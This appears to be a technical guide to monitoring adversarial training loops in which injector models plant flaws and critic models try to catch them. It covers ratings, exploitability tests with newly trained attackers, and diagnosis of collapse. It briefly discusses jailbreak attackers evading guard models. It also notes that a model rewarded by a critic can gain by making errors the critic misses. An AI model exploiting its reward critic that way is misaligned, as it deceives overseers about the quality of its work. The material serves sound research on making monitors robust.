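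Multidimensional Elo gives each player a pair of numbers (*a*, *b*) as well as a rating, and adds *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ*a*ⱼ to the rating difference between players *i* and *j*. With this term, the model can represent a cycle in which the first player is favoured over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first. It predicted the right favourite in all three pairings of such a cycle, and across eight Go programs it reduced the prediction error from 0.85 to 0.35.

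For injectors and critics, the corresponding formula is

logit(*e*ᵢⱼ) = (*I*ᵢ − *C*ⱼ)/174 + *u*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ

where *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are short lists of numbers describing what kinds of flaw the injector makes and the critic misses. With two numbers in each list, the formula reproduces the three-by-three cycle exactly. It would do the same for any three-by-three table, because it then has as many free parameters as the table has cells. A larger table allows a real test, in which the researchers hide some cells, fit the formula to the others and compare its predictions for the hidden cells with those of ordinary ratings.

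Ratings can mislead even without a cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes three players of whom the first narrowly beats the other two, while the second beats the third almost every time. Elo can rank the second player first because of its one-sided wins. Similarly, suppose one critic misses 20% of the flaws from each of three injectors, and another misses 22%, 22% and 2%. The second critic has the higher rating, although it is slightly worse against two of the three injectors. If the third injector is an early checkpoint whose flaws no longer matter, the first critic is the better one despite its lower rating.

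### When a rating is a fair summary

A rating is a fair summary if the table has matches well away from the diagonal, the ratings predict those matches within sampling error, and the anchor and pool stay the same between reports. New checkpoints can join later by playing the existing pool, with the old ratings held fixed.

The average results from Pahwa and colleagues' cross-checkpoint matrix, which the skill formula fitted well, roughly pass the second test. The mismatch between early and late models is only 34 rating points, compared with 616 in the loop that exposed the three-by-three cycle. But averages can hide larger misfits in single cells, so each cell needs the same comparison before anyone relies on the ratings.

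Even ratings that predict results well within a pool may not reflect how its players would do against others. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* warns of this when all the players use a restricted set of strategies. To check, it rated its agents again against a different pool and found nearly the same relationship between model size and rating. Injectors and critics from a single run are an especially restricted pool, since each side has trained only on what the other produced.

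## Testing against frozen and newly trained opponents

A run's own checkpoints can reveal only weaknesses that one of its injectors has already exploited. Suppose no injector in a mathematics run ever confuses minutes with hours. The critic might miss every error of that kind, but the cross-checkpoint matrix would not show it, because no column contains such an error.

Finding these weaknesses requires flaws from another source. Using an injector from a different model family that is kept out of training takes the least compute. Freezing one side and continuing to train the other takes more, and training a new injector from scratch against the frozen critic takes the most.

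### An injector from outside the run

The outside injector works on the same source tasks as the run's own injectors, and the flaws it inserts go through the same validity check. A general-purpose model with a good prompt is enough. The researchers must not train on these flaws or use them to choose a checkpoint, because either would tailor the critic to this injector too.

If the critic misses only 15% of the outside injector's flaws, those flaws may just be easy. Pahwa and colleagues argue that a reviewer is worst at catching flaws written by models from its own family, so flaws from another family could be easier for reasons unrelated to training. Running the critic from before play on the same flaws helps to show whether the critic has improved. If the earlier critic missed 35% of them, the later critic's improvement has carried over to the outside injector.

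Pahwa and colleagues tested their critic on changes made by an injector from a separate run, which the critic had never trained against. The critic's balanced accuracy was 62.3%. They warn against comparing this with the supervised model's 59.3%, because the two scores come from different sets of changes. An injector from a separate run of the same system is also probably more like the training injectors than one from another family would be.

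Even a very low evasion rate is weak evidence that the critic is hard to beat, because the outside injector was not trained to find this critic's weaknesses. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a player for a small poker game. It was slightly easier to exploit than a player that chose its moves at random. A nearly perfect program beat it but won only 30% of what a specialised opponent could have won. Such programs are designed to have few weaknesses, not to exploit an opponent's. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing at random leaves no weakness to exploit, but it only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock.

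### Freezing one side

Once the critic is frozen, the injector has an ordinary training problem because its opponent no longer changes. In the earlier cycle of three, the third critic misses 10% of the current injector's flaws but 50% of the first injector's. If researchers freeze that critic and keep training the injector, the injector can return to the old flaws and raise its evasion rate from 10% to at least 50%.

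Some rise in the injectors' evasion rate is normal against a frozen critic, because the critic cannot adapt. In the code-review system's frozen-critic control, the rate rose and then levelled off. A plateau does not prove that no better injector exists, since the injector being trained may have stopped exploring.

Freezing the injector instead, while continuing to train the critic, tests whether the critic has learned all it can from the current flaws. If the evasion rate falls from 10% to 2% without more false alarms, the critic still had more to learn. If the rate stays at 10%, the remaining flaws may be too hard for this critic, or their labels may be wrong.

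### Whether the critic needs an adapting opponent

Freezing the injector from the start of training instead measures how much the critic gains from an opponent that adapts. In Pahwa and colleagues' frozen-injector control, the injectors did not change after supervised training. The table compares this control's result on the four unseen applications with those of other versions of the system.

| Training after the supervised stage | Balanced accuracy |
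|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Critics against a frozen injector | 60.8% |
| One critic and one injector, both adapting | 61.4% |
| Four critics and four injectors, all adapting | 64.8% |

The full system gained 5.5 points over supervised training, while critics that faced a frozen injector gained only 1.5. About 73% of the gain therefore depended on injectors that could change. Pahwa and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that the gain "vanishes" against a frozen opponent. They give no margin of error for the 60.8%, but the standard error of a difference in their similar comparisons was 0.4 to 0.6 points. If it was about the same here, the 4-point loss is far too large to be chance, and the remaining 1.5-point gain is probably real too.

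They attribute the loss to overfitting, because a critic trained against a frozen injector encounters only one distribution of attacks. But this control removed variety as well as adaptation. All four injectors start as copies of one model and diverge only through training, so freezing them at the start keeps them identical. Variety seems to matter, since critics did only 0.6 points better with a single adapting injector than with a frozen one. That comparison is also confounded, because the single-injector run had only one critic. Training critics against a varied set of frozen injectors, such as late checkpoints from an earlier run, would help separate the effects of variety and adaptation.

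The jailbreak version gave a similar result. The final attacker succeeded 9.3% of the time against the guard from the two-sided run and 18.6% against a guard that had trained with a frozen attacker. Even training with a frozen attacker helped, since the two-sided run's guard was still letting through 31.5% of the same attacker's prompts at the halfway point. But the comparison favours the two-sided guard, because only that guard had trained on this attacker's prompts. It would be fairer to train a new attacker against each guard, with equal budgets.

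In OpenAI's GPT-Red experiments, Wallace and colleagues likewise found that defenders became more robust when trained against attackers that were also learning than against frozen ones.

### Exploitability

The exploitability of a critic is how much the best possible injector would gain over the current one if the critic were frozen. If *e*(*I*, *C*) is injector *I*'s evasion rate against critic *C*, then

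*X*(*C*) = max over all *I* of *e*(*I*, *C*) − *e*(*I*_now, *C*)

Game theorists usually measure the gain relative to the result of perfect play on both sides. Nobody knows that result for injectors and critics, so the current injector has to serve as the reference. But *X* then falls whenever the current injector improves, even if the critic stays the same, so the maximum evasion rate is better for comparing two critics.

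Suppose a critic misses 10% of the current injector's flaws, 15% of an outside injector's, and 55% of those from a new injector trained against it. Its exploitability is at least 55 − 10 = 45 percentage points. With 200 valid flaws from each injector, the margins of error are about 4, 5 and 7 points, so the 10% and 15% rates are not clearly different, but 55% is far above both. The critic can therefore catch most flaws from an injector that was never trained against it and still be vulnerable to one that was.

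Such flaws matter more when a critic supplies the reward for training another model than when it reviews honest work. The model being trained can get more reward by making errors that the critic misses, much as the new injector does. Honest work will rarely contain these flaws, so natural-error tests are a better guide to how a critic will perform on it.

### Training the new injector

When training a new injector "from scratch", a copy of the injector from before play is a better starting point than an untrained model. When Pahwa and colleagues skipped the supervised stage, only 6% of the injector's changes passed the validity check. At that rate, both attempts at an assignment would fail 88% of the time, leaving almost nothing to learn from.

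Continuing from the current injector is faster, but the search then starts from behavior the injector has already learned during the run. Researchers can try both starting points and keep whichever injector evades the critic more often.

The test can take nearly as much computing time as the original run. In the code-review system, a run puts 2,000 injector-written changes through the slow validity check. The critics review stored changes, so skipping their training saves little time. Timbers and colleagues used 68 specialised chips for a day to train an opponent in a game as large as chess or Go. Most developers will therefore test only a few checkpoints, such as the first, middle and last.

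Even a few checkpoints can show a trend. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) trains new opponents from scratch against saved checkpoints to estimate exploitability in games too large for an exact calculation. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does the same for a program that plays Liar's Poker and finds that the new opponents won less against more advanced checkpoints. If new injectors evaded later checkpoints of a critic less often, without a rise in false alarms, that would be good evidence that the critic was improving.

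### Why a trained opponent gives only a lower bound

The best possible injector does at least as well as any trained one. The trained injector's evasion rate is therefore a lower bound on the maximum, and the true exploitability may be much higher.

The bound is tighter in some games than in others. In two small games where Timbers and colleagues could calculate the exact answer, opponents trained with neural networks won 86% to 97% of the maximum possible. In a much larger poker game, a trained opponent won only 69% of what it could have won from a player that always calls, while a simple search with a hand-written rule won 99%. A short list of hand-designed tricks is therefore worth trying on the critic in addition to trained opponents.

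Training a new opponent can also fail to find any weakness. In chess, Timbers and colleagues' new opponent learned to beat an early checkpoint of their AlphaZero program but not the later ones. They suspect that it had no wins against the later checkpoints to learn from. A new injector can stall in the same way, so graded rewards are useful in this test too.

The test result depends on the training budget. In this invented example, the new injector's evasion rate varies with the number of checked attempts it trains on.

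| Checked attempts | Critic before play | Critic after play |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 30% |
| 2,000 | 70% | 55% |

The current injector evades the later critic 10% of the time, so a test that stopped at 500 attempts would put that critic's exploitability at 2 points, instead of the 45 found at 2,000 attempts. The evasion rate is still rising at 2,000, so 45 points is probably too low as well. The later critic is harder to exploit than the earlier one at every budget, which is evidence that play improved it.

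Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring the effort needed to find a weakness. A strong chess player that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a player that always resigns, but the clever line takes much longer to find. When they gave their Go program more time to search for moves, the newly trained opponent took longer to learn how to beat it.

The lower bound applies to the injector's true evasion rate. A measured rate can be too high by chance, especially for the best of several trained injectors, so the final measurement should use new source tasks. Similarly, *DREAM* (2020), which presents a poker-playing method, trains an opponent against a frozen player and then measures the result over a million new hands.

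### How validity rules change the result

Exploitability also depends on what counts as a valid flaw. In Go, Timbers and colleagues' new opponent won by exploiting how their program handled the end of the game. This weakness existed only under the computer rules, which counted dead stones. Human players would have removed those stones and given the win to the program.

A narrow validity check hides weaknesses in the same way. In the code-review system, a new injector would receive no reward for a flaw outside the exploits' fixed list, even if the critic would easily miss it. Allowing more kinds of flaw can raise the maximum evasion rate but cannot lower it.

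A check that accepts harmless edits has the opposite effect. Suppose 40% of the new injector's accepted flaws are harmless and the critic correctly passes 95% of those. The correction formula from the label audit reduces the 55% evasion rate to (0.55 − 0.40 × 0.95) / 0.60, or 28%. If the current injector's flaws are all genuine, the estimated exploitability falls from 45 points to 18. The new injector has trained for a long time against both the critic and the validity check, so its flaws need their own audit.

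The pass rate matters too. An injector that gets only 5% of its attempts past the check, but evades the critic with 55% of those valid flaws, would produce about 28 successful flaws per 1,000 attempts. A current injector with a 70% pass rate and 10% evasion would produce 70. Setting a minimum pass rate before the test keeps an injector that rarely produces valid flaws from determining the result.

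### The duality gap

Researchers who train image generators have used a similar measure for both sides at once. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed tracking the duality gap, which compares the best opponent for the current generator with the best opponent for the current discriminator. For an injector *I* and a critic *C*, let *L* be the critic's average error, meaning 1 minus its balanced accuracy. The gap is

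*DG*(*I*, *C*) = max over *I*′ of *L*(*I*′, *C*) − min over *C*′ of *L*(*I*, *C*′)

Evasion alone would not work here, because the best critic would then be one that flags everything.

Continuing the example, suppose the critic wrongly flags 10% of clean items. Its average error is then 10% against the current injector and 32.5% against the new one. If a critic retrained against the frozen current injector gets its error down to 6%, the gap is 26.5 points. The new injector accounts for 22.5 of those points and the retrained critic for 4, so the injector has more room to improve than the critic.

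The duality gap is never negative, and it is zero when neither side could do better by changing alone. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) notes that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does so efficiently in general. Grnarova and colleagues instead estimate it by continuing to train each side against its frozen opponent for a fixed number of steps. They use separate data for the original training, finding the strongest opponents, and the final measurement.

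In a test with eight clusters of points, the estimated gap ended at 0.04 when the generator covered all eight, and at 13 when it had collapsed onto two. When a generator of handwritten digits settled on a single digit, the gap stayed flat but well above zero, so the level matters as well as the trend. The ranking of five models was the same at 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 training steps, but the estimates themselves changed with the number of steps, so comparisons between critics should train every new injector for the same number.

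The gap can be small even when the critic is poor. If a generator's images match the real ones perfectly, the discriminator can do no better than chance, and the gap can be zero. An injector could produce the same result by inserting flaws that no available critic can detect.

Grnarova and colleagues also tried an estimate that takes less compute because it picks the strongest opponents from saved snapshots instead of training new ones. It worked better with snapshots from both earlier and later in training than with earlier ones alone. For injectors and critics, however, this shortcut again leaves untested any strategy that the run has not already produced.

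## From readings to a diagnosis

Training a new injector can take nearly as much compute as the run itself, so a monitoring plan reserves such tests for a few checkpoints. It includes frequent readings that need no extra compute, such as the share of insertions that pass the validity check. No single reading identifies a failure, so the plan also needs rules for combining them.

### A schedule for a ten-round run

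This schedule assumes one injector, one critic, a pass rate of 70%, and eleven checkpoints of each model, counting the pair from before play.

| When | Measurement | Sample | Model calls in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | Pass rate by stage, flag rates, groups with equal rewards, clipping rate, spread of the critic's confidence | All training items | 0 |
| Every round | Label audit by human readers | 100 evasions, 50 catches, 50 clean items | 0 |
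| Every round | Mix of flaw types on fixed source tasks | 200 valid insertions | 5,300 |
| Every round | Development set of natural errors | 400 flawed items, 400 clean | 8,800 |
| Every two rounds | New cells of the cross-checkpoint matrix | 200 stored insertions per cell | 24,200 |
| Every two rounds | Stored flaws from an outside injector | 200 valid flaws | 1,500 |
| Before release | Sealed natural-error set, for the first and the chosen critic | 500 flawed items, 3,000 clean | 7,000 |
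| Before release | New injectors against the first, middle and last critics | 2,000 attempts each, then 200 valid flaws | 11,700 |

The total is about 58,500 calls. The matrix takes 41% of them, and using every second checkpoint would save 17,000.

The count excludes the validity checks, one for each of about 10,300 insertion attempts. In a system like SPC, if each check used four solutions from the original step and four from the altered one, the checks would add about 82,000 solver calls, more than everything else combined. Training needs far more attempts. In its first round, SPC's injector trained on 2,000 valid errors that the critic had missed. At the pass and evasion rates that Chen and colleagues report, collecting those errors takes about 45,000 attempts if the critic sees each valid error once.

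Human time may cost more than computing. The audits come to 2,000 readings, or about 170 hours at five minutes each.

Measuring diversity every round matters because an injector can collapse almost immediately. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) studied R-Zero, the loop in which a proposer writes mathematics questions for a solver. Nearly all of the proposer's decline happened between the first and second rounds. On the paper's difficulty scale, where questions above 0.7 are too easy to train on, the average for a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.50 to 0.86. Two common diversity measures, word overlap between questions and distance from earlier questions, stayed flat throughout.

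Labels can also get worse every round. In the same experiments, between 56% and 81% of the proposer's answers were correct in the first round, and between 32% and 39% were correct in the last.

Testing also has to continue to the end of the run, because a run that looks successful early on can get worse later. Li and colleagues found that R-Zero's average score on mathematics benchmarks peaked at 49.1% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% by the fifth.

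### Setting thresholds from healthy runs

Three short baseline runs of four rounds each give twelve readings of each signal for setting alarm thresholds. Some signals drift even when training goes well, so it is best to subtract each round's average across the runs before estimating the standard deviation. The estimate is then accurate to within about 25%.

Narrow limits produce too many false alarms. Ten signals over ten rounds make 100 readings, and with limits at two standard deviations a healthy run would set off about five false alarms. With limits at three, about one healthy run in four would have at least one. Requiring two consecutive readings beyond two standard deviations on the same side reduces the proportion to about one in eleven. These figures assume independent, normally distributed readings, so they are only a guide.

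The baseline runs must be healthy, meaning that the critic improved on natural errors without raising more false alarms. Otherwise, a failure will fall within the normal limits.

When the injector's reward depends on the critics' confidence, the spread of that confidence should have a minimum. If critics gave every item the same confidence, the injector would earn the same reward however well it hid a flaw. In the code-review system, the standard deviation of the critics' average confidence stayed above 0.18.

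Chance variation in small samples can look like oscillation. In the earlier experiment where Pahwa and colleagues changed prompts but not weights, the evasion rate over successive six-round windows was 50%, 25%, 75%, 67%, 50% and 0%. Each window contained only two to four flawed items, and all six values are within the range expected from an injector with a constant 45% evasion rate.

### What each failure looks like

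| Failure | In-loop evasion | Label audit | Mix of flaws | Natural errors and clean items | Cross-checkpoint matrix | Outside or new injector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injector collapse | Often falls once the critic learns the flaw | Passes | Narrows and stays narrow | Recall falls on neglected types | Late critics miss more early flaws | Succeeds with neglected types |
| Critic collapse | Near 0% or 100% | Passes | Any | Flags nearly everything or nearly nothing | Whole row near 0% or 100% | Same rate as the run's own injector |
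| Cycling | Steady or swinging | Passes | Old mixes return | Recall on each type rises and falls | High rates recur at regular gaps | Succeeds by returning to old flaws |
| Overfitting to the injector | Steady or falling | Passes | Can stay varied | Flat or worse | Can look like steady progress | Evades more than the run's own injector |
| Stall | Heads towards 0% or 100% | Passes | Static or drifting | Levels off | The stuck side's checkpoints perform alike | May fail too, for lack of wins to learn from |
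| Corrupted labels | Often rises | Finds wrong labels | Often narrows to one harmless edit | More false alarms on similar clean items | Some columns high against every critic | High if the same edits pass the check |

Ratings have no column because they come from the same matches as the matrix.

The label audit comes first because wrong labels can produce the readings in any other row. Accuracy on clean items comes next because it takes almost no extra work to measure and can show that the critic gives every item the same verdict. After that, the mix of flaws and the natural-error scores usually narrow the possibilities to two or three, and matches between checkpoints or tests against new opponents can distinguish between those.

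The design of the game also helps identify the likely failure. According to *Substitution of the Fittest*, a task with several objectives makes overspecialisation more likely, and a game that favours one side makes disengagement more likely. SPC's injector was outmatched from the start, so a stall was a reasonable first suspicion.

### Failures that are easy to confuse

**Cycling and forgetting** both make a late critic miss flaws that an earlier critic caught. In a cycle, the injector also keeps returning to those flaws. The test for telling the two apart is to play each new injector against the early critics and compare its mix of flaws with the mixes from earlier rounds.

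In the code-review system, the critic caught 94.2% of flaws that had evaded earlier critics. Pahwa and colleagues count this as evidence against forgetting, but it is indirect, because forgetting would mean missing flaws that earlier critics caught. Their jailbreak results are more convincing. The final guard let through only 5.1% of prompts from the attacker saved a quarter of the way through training and 6.4% from the one saved halfway through, so it cannot have forgotten much.

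*Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* distinguishes forgetting from overspecialisation, in which a player learns to beat some opponents and neglects the rest. Running earlier critics on the flaws a later critic missed shows whether it forgot how to catch them or, as in overspecialisation, never learned. If an earlier critic catches them, the later one has forgotten.

The in-loop evasion rate approaches zero both when the critic is strong and when the injector has stalled. If the injector is still improving, each new version evades the first critic more often than the last, whereas if it has stalled, that rate stays flat. Training a new injector against the frozen critic then tests whether training could have found better attacks.

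The cause of a stall matters because the remedies differ. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), a paper on coevolving populations, lists two common triggers for what it calls detachment: the losing side's attempts all score about the same, so it drifts at random, or the two sides adapt at different speeds. The share of injector groups whose rewards are all equal helps to distinguish these triggers. If nearly every group is tied, the injector needs graded rewards or an easier critic. If most groups still contain both wins and losses, giving the injector more updates per round is worth trying first.

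A loop can also run out of useful material. In Pu and colleagues' Python experiments, accuracy rose quickly until about step 160, more slowly until step 440, and then stopped rising. Late in their strictly gated runs, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training pool. Loosening the gate did not help, and Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside instead.

Injector collapse and critic overfitting can both raise the critic's win rate while its recall on natural errors falls. The obvious way to distinguish them is to check how varied the injector's flaws are, but recall by flaw type is useful too. After an injector collapse, the critic's recall should fall most on the types of flaw that the injector has dropped. If the injector's flaws are still varied and recall is falling on all types, the critic has probably overfitted to this injector's style.

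**Cycling and an unstable penalty.** Pahwa and colleagues adjust the penalty for false alarms automatically and warn that it can oscillate. The critic then alternates between stricter and more lenient, and evasion rises and falls with it. Plotting the penalty beside the critic's flag rate on fixed clean items reveals this, especially if the mix of flaws is stable. They calculate the penalty from a moving average to damp the oscillation.

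*Governing Strategic Dynamics* notes that two partly detached populations can also oscillate, so swings in the win rate do not rule out a stall.

### A worked diagnosis

In a hypothetical mathematics run, the critic's win rate on valid flaws rises from 70% in round 4 to 88% in round 7, well outside the baseline range, so evasion falls from 30% to 12%. The critic has therefore not begun to accept everything. It may have improved or become stricter, or the injector may have become weaker or more repetitive.

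In an audit of the labels, readers find 3 harmless edits among 100 evasions and 1 among 50 catches. The audit includes catches because a critic that had learned to flag harmless edits would have moved them out of the evasions. Harmless edits are rare in both groups, so corrupted labels are not the main cause.

On the fixed source tasks, the effective number of flaw types has dropped from 4.6 to 1.9, and calculation errors have risen from 35% of the injector's flaws in round 4 to 85% now. Because the tasks are fixed, the shift comes from a change in the injector. Its mix of flaws was almost the same in rounds 6 and 7, which rules out a cycle that changes every round, but not a slower one. Narrowing is not harmful by itself, since an injector might concentrate on calculation errors because they are the critic's one remaining weakness.

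The critic's balanced accuracy on the natural-error set has fallen from 74% to 70%, which shows that there is harm. Of the 800 items, the round-7 critic gets 66 wrong that the round-4 critic got right, and 34 right that the round-4 critic got wrong. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large (*z* = 3.2). Accuracy on clean items is unchanged, so the whole loss is in recall. That rules out a critic that has merely become stricter, because a stricter critic would catch more flaws and raise more false alarms. It also rules out a critic that gives every item the same verdict.

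Among the natural errors, recall has risen 2 points on the 240 calculation errors and fallen 23 points on the other 160. The drop is in the error types that the injector has almost stopped producing.

The critic now misses the outside injector's 200 stored flaws 34% of the time, up from 22%. The flaws have not changed, so the critic must have become worse at catching them. The win rate therefore cannot have risen because the critic became stronger in general.

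The injector has probably collapsed onto calculation errors, and the critic, which now trains on little else, is probably forgetting the other types. In the checkpoint matches, the round-7 critic misses 45% of the round-4 injector's stored flaws, compared with 30% for the round-4 critic, which is consistent with forgetting. But the critic may also have adapted to the latest injector's style, and the readings so far are not enough to separate that effect from the effect of the narrow error mix.

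To isolate the effect of the mix of error types, the team trains two copies of the round-7 critic on equal numbers of stored insertions from rounds 1 to 4, with the same clean items and settings. One copy's insertions contain the five types in equal shares, and the other's are 85% calculation errors. Both copies learn from the same old injectors, so only the mix differs.

- If only the copy with the even mix recovers on natural errors and the outside injector's flaws, the narrow mix caused the loss.
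- If both recover, the main problem was probably the latest injector's style.
- If neither recovers, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the size of the updates.

Dineen and colleagues used a related test to measure the value of generated questions separately from the rest of the loop. They took the fifth-round questions from several 8-billion-parameter runs, kept those whose answers an outside model confirmed, and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. Training on questions from ordinary R-Zero gave an average score of 38.2%, compared with 41.3% for questions from their modified version, which randomly blocks part of the proposer's vocabulary to keep its output varied. The share of questions that passed the check ranged from 20% to 31% across runs, which is a reason to use sets of equal size in such a test.

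If the diagnosis is correct, the repair should start with the injector. Training the critic on old flaws can restore its recall for a while, but recall will fall again if 85% of the errors the injector produces are still calculation errors.

### Chance between runs

The worked diagnosis explains one run. It does not show whether the training method tends to cause that failure, because the same method can succeed with one random seed and collapse with another.

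The standard code-review system collapsed in 1 of 12 runs. Without the evictions and the bonus for being different, it collapsed in 5 of 12. Pahwa and colleagues also tried a version that compared each model with the average over different assignments instead of with another model on the same assignment, and it collapsed in 3 of 12 runs.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if two versions are equally likely to collapse. In the comparison of 3 with 1, four of the 24 runs collapsed. The chance that at least three of those four belong to one particular version is

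(220 × 12 + 495) / 10,626 = 0.295

Counting splits in either direction doubles this to 0.59. The same calculation gives 0.16 for 5 collapses against 1, so the counts alone don't settle either comparison. One collapse in 12 is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 38%, and five in 12 is compatible with a rate from 15% to 72%.

The difference between 5 collapses and 1 would still not be statistically significant if the runs were paired by seed. The *p*-value would be 0.13 if the seed that collapsed in the standard version also collapsed in the other version, and 0.22 if it didn't.

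Accuracy scores give more information per run than a count of collapses. The drop in accuracy without the evictions and the bonus was statistically significant, which is better evidence that those features help than the collapse counts are. In the other comparison, final accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.1 points across seeds, compared with 0.8 for the standard version. A difference that large would be unlikely by chance if the scores were roughly normally distributed, although a few collapsed runs could produce it.

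More seeds would help, but it would take many of them. If the collapse rates stayed the same, 24 seeds per version would give 10 collapses against 2, with a *p*-value of about 0.02. Detecting the smaller difference would take about 48 seeds per version, or 96 runs, and even then 12 collapses against 4 would give a *p*-value of about 0.05.

For the same reason, a few successful runs are weak evidence of stability. A method that collapses a quarter of the time will produce three healthy runs in a row 42% of the time. It takes 11 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a collapse. In the worked diagnosis, training each copy of the critic with several seeds would guard against mistaking one lucky run for a recovery.

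### Choosing a checkpoint and reporting its score

A score used to choose a checkpoint should not also be reported as the result. For R-Zero, reporting the best round instead of the last would have added 6.2 points to the reported score.

Dineen and colleagues avoid the problem by always reporting the final round, and they do not pick the best run afterwards. That is fair, but it can mean reporting a critic that nobody would deploy. The schedule above avoids both problems because it uses the development set to choose the critic and the sealed set to produce the reported score.

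Picking the best seed causes the same bias. If the scores from 12 runs of one method have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as they did in the code-review system, the best score will be about 2.4 points above the average by chance. That is twice the measured benefit of the evictions and the diversity bonus.
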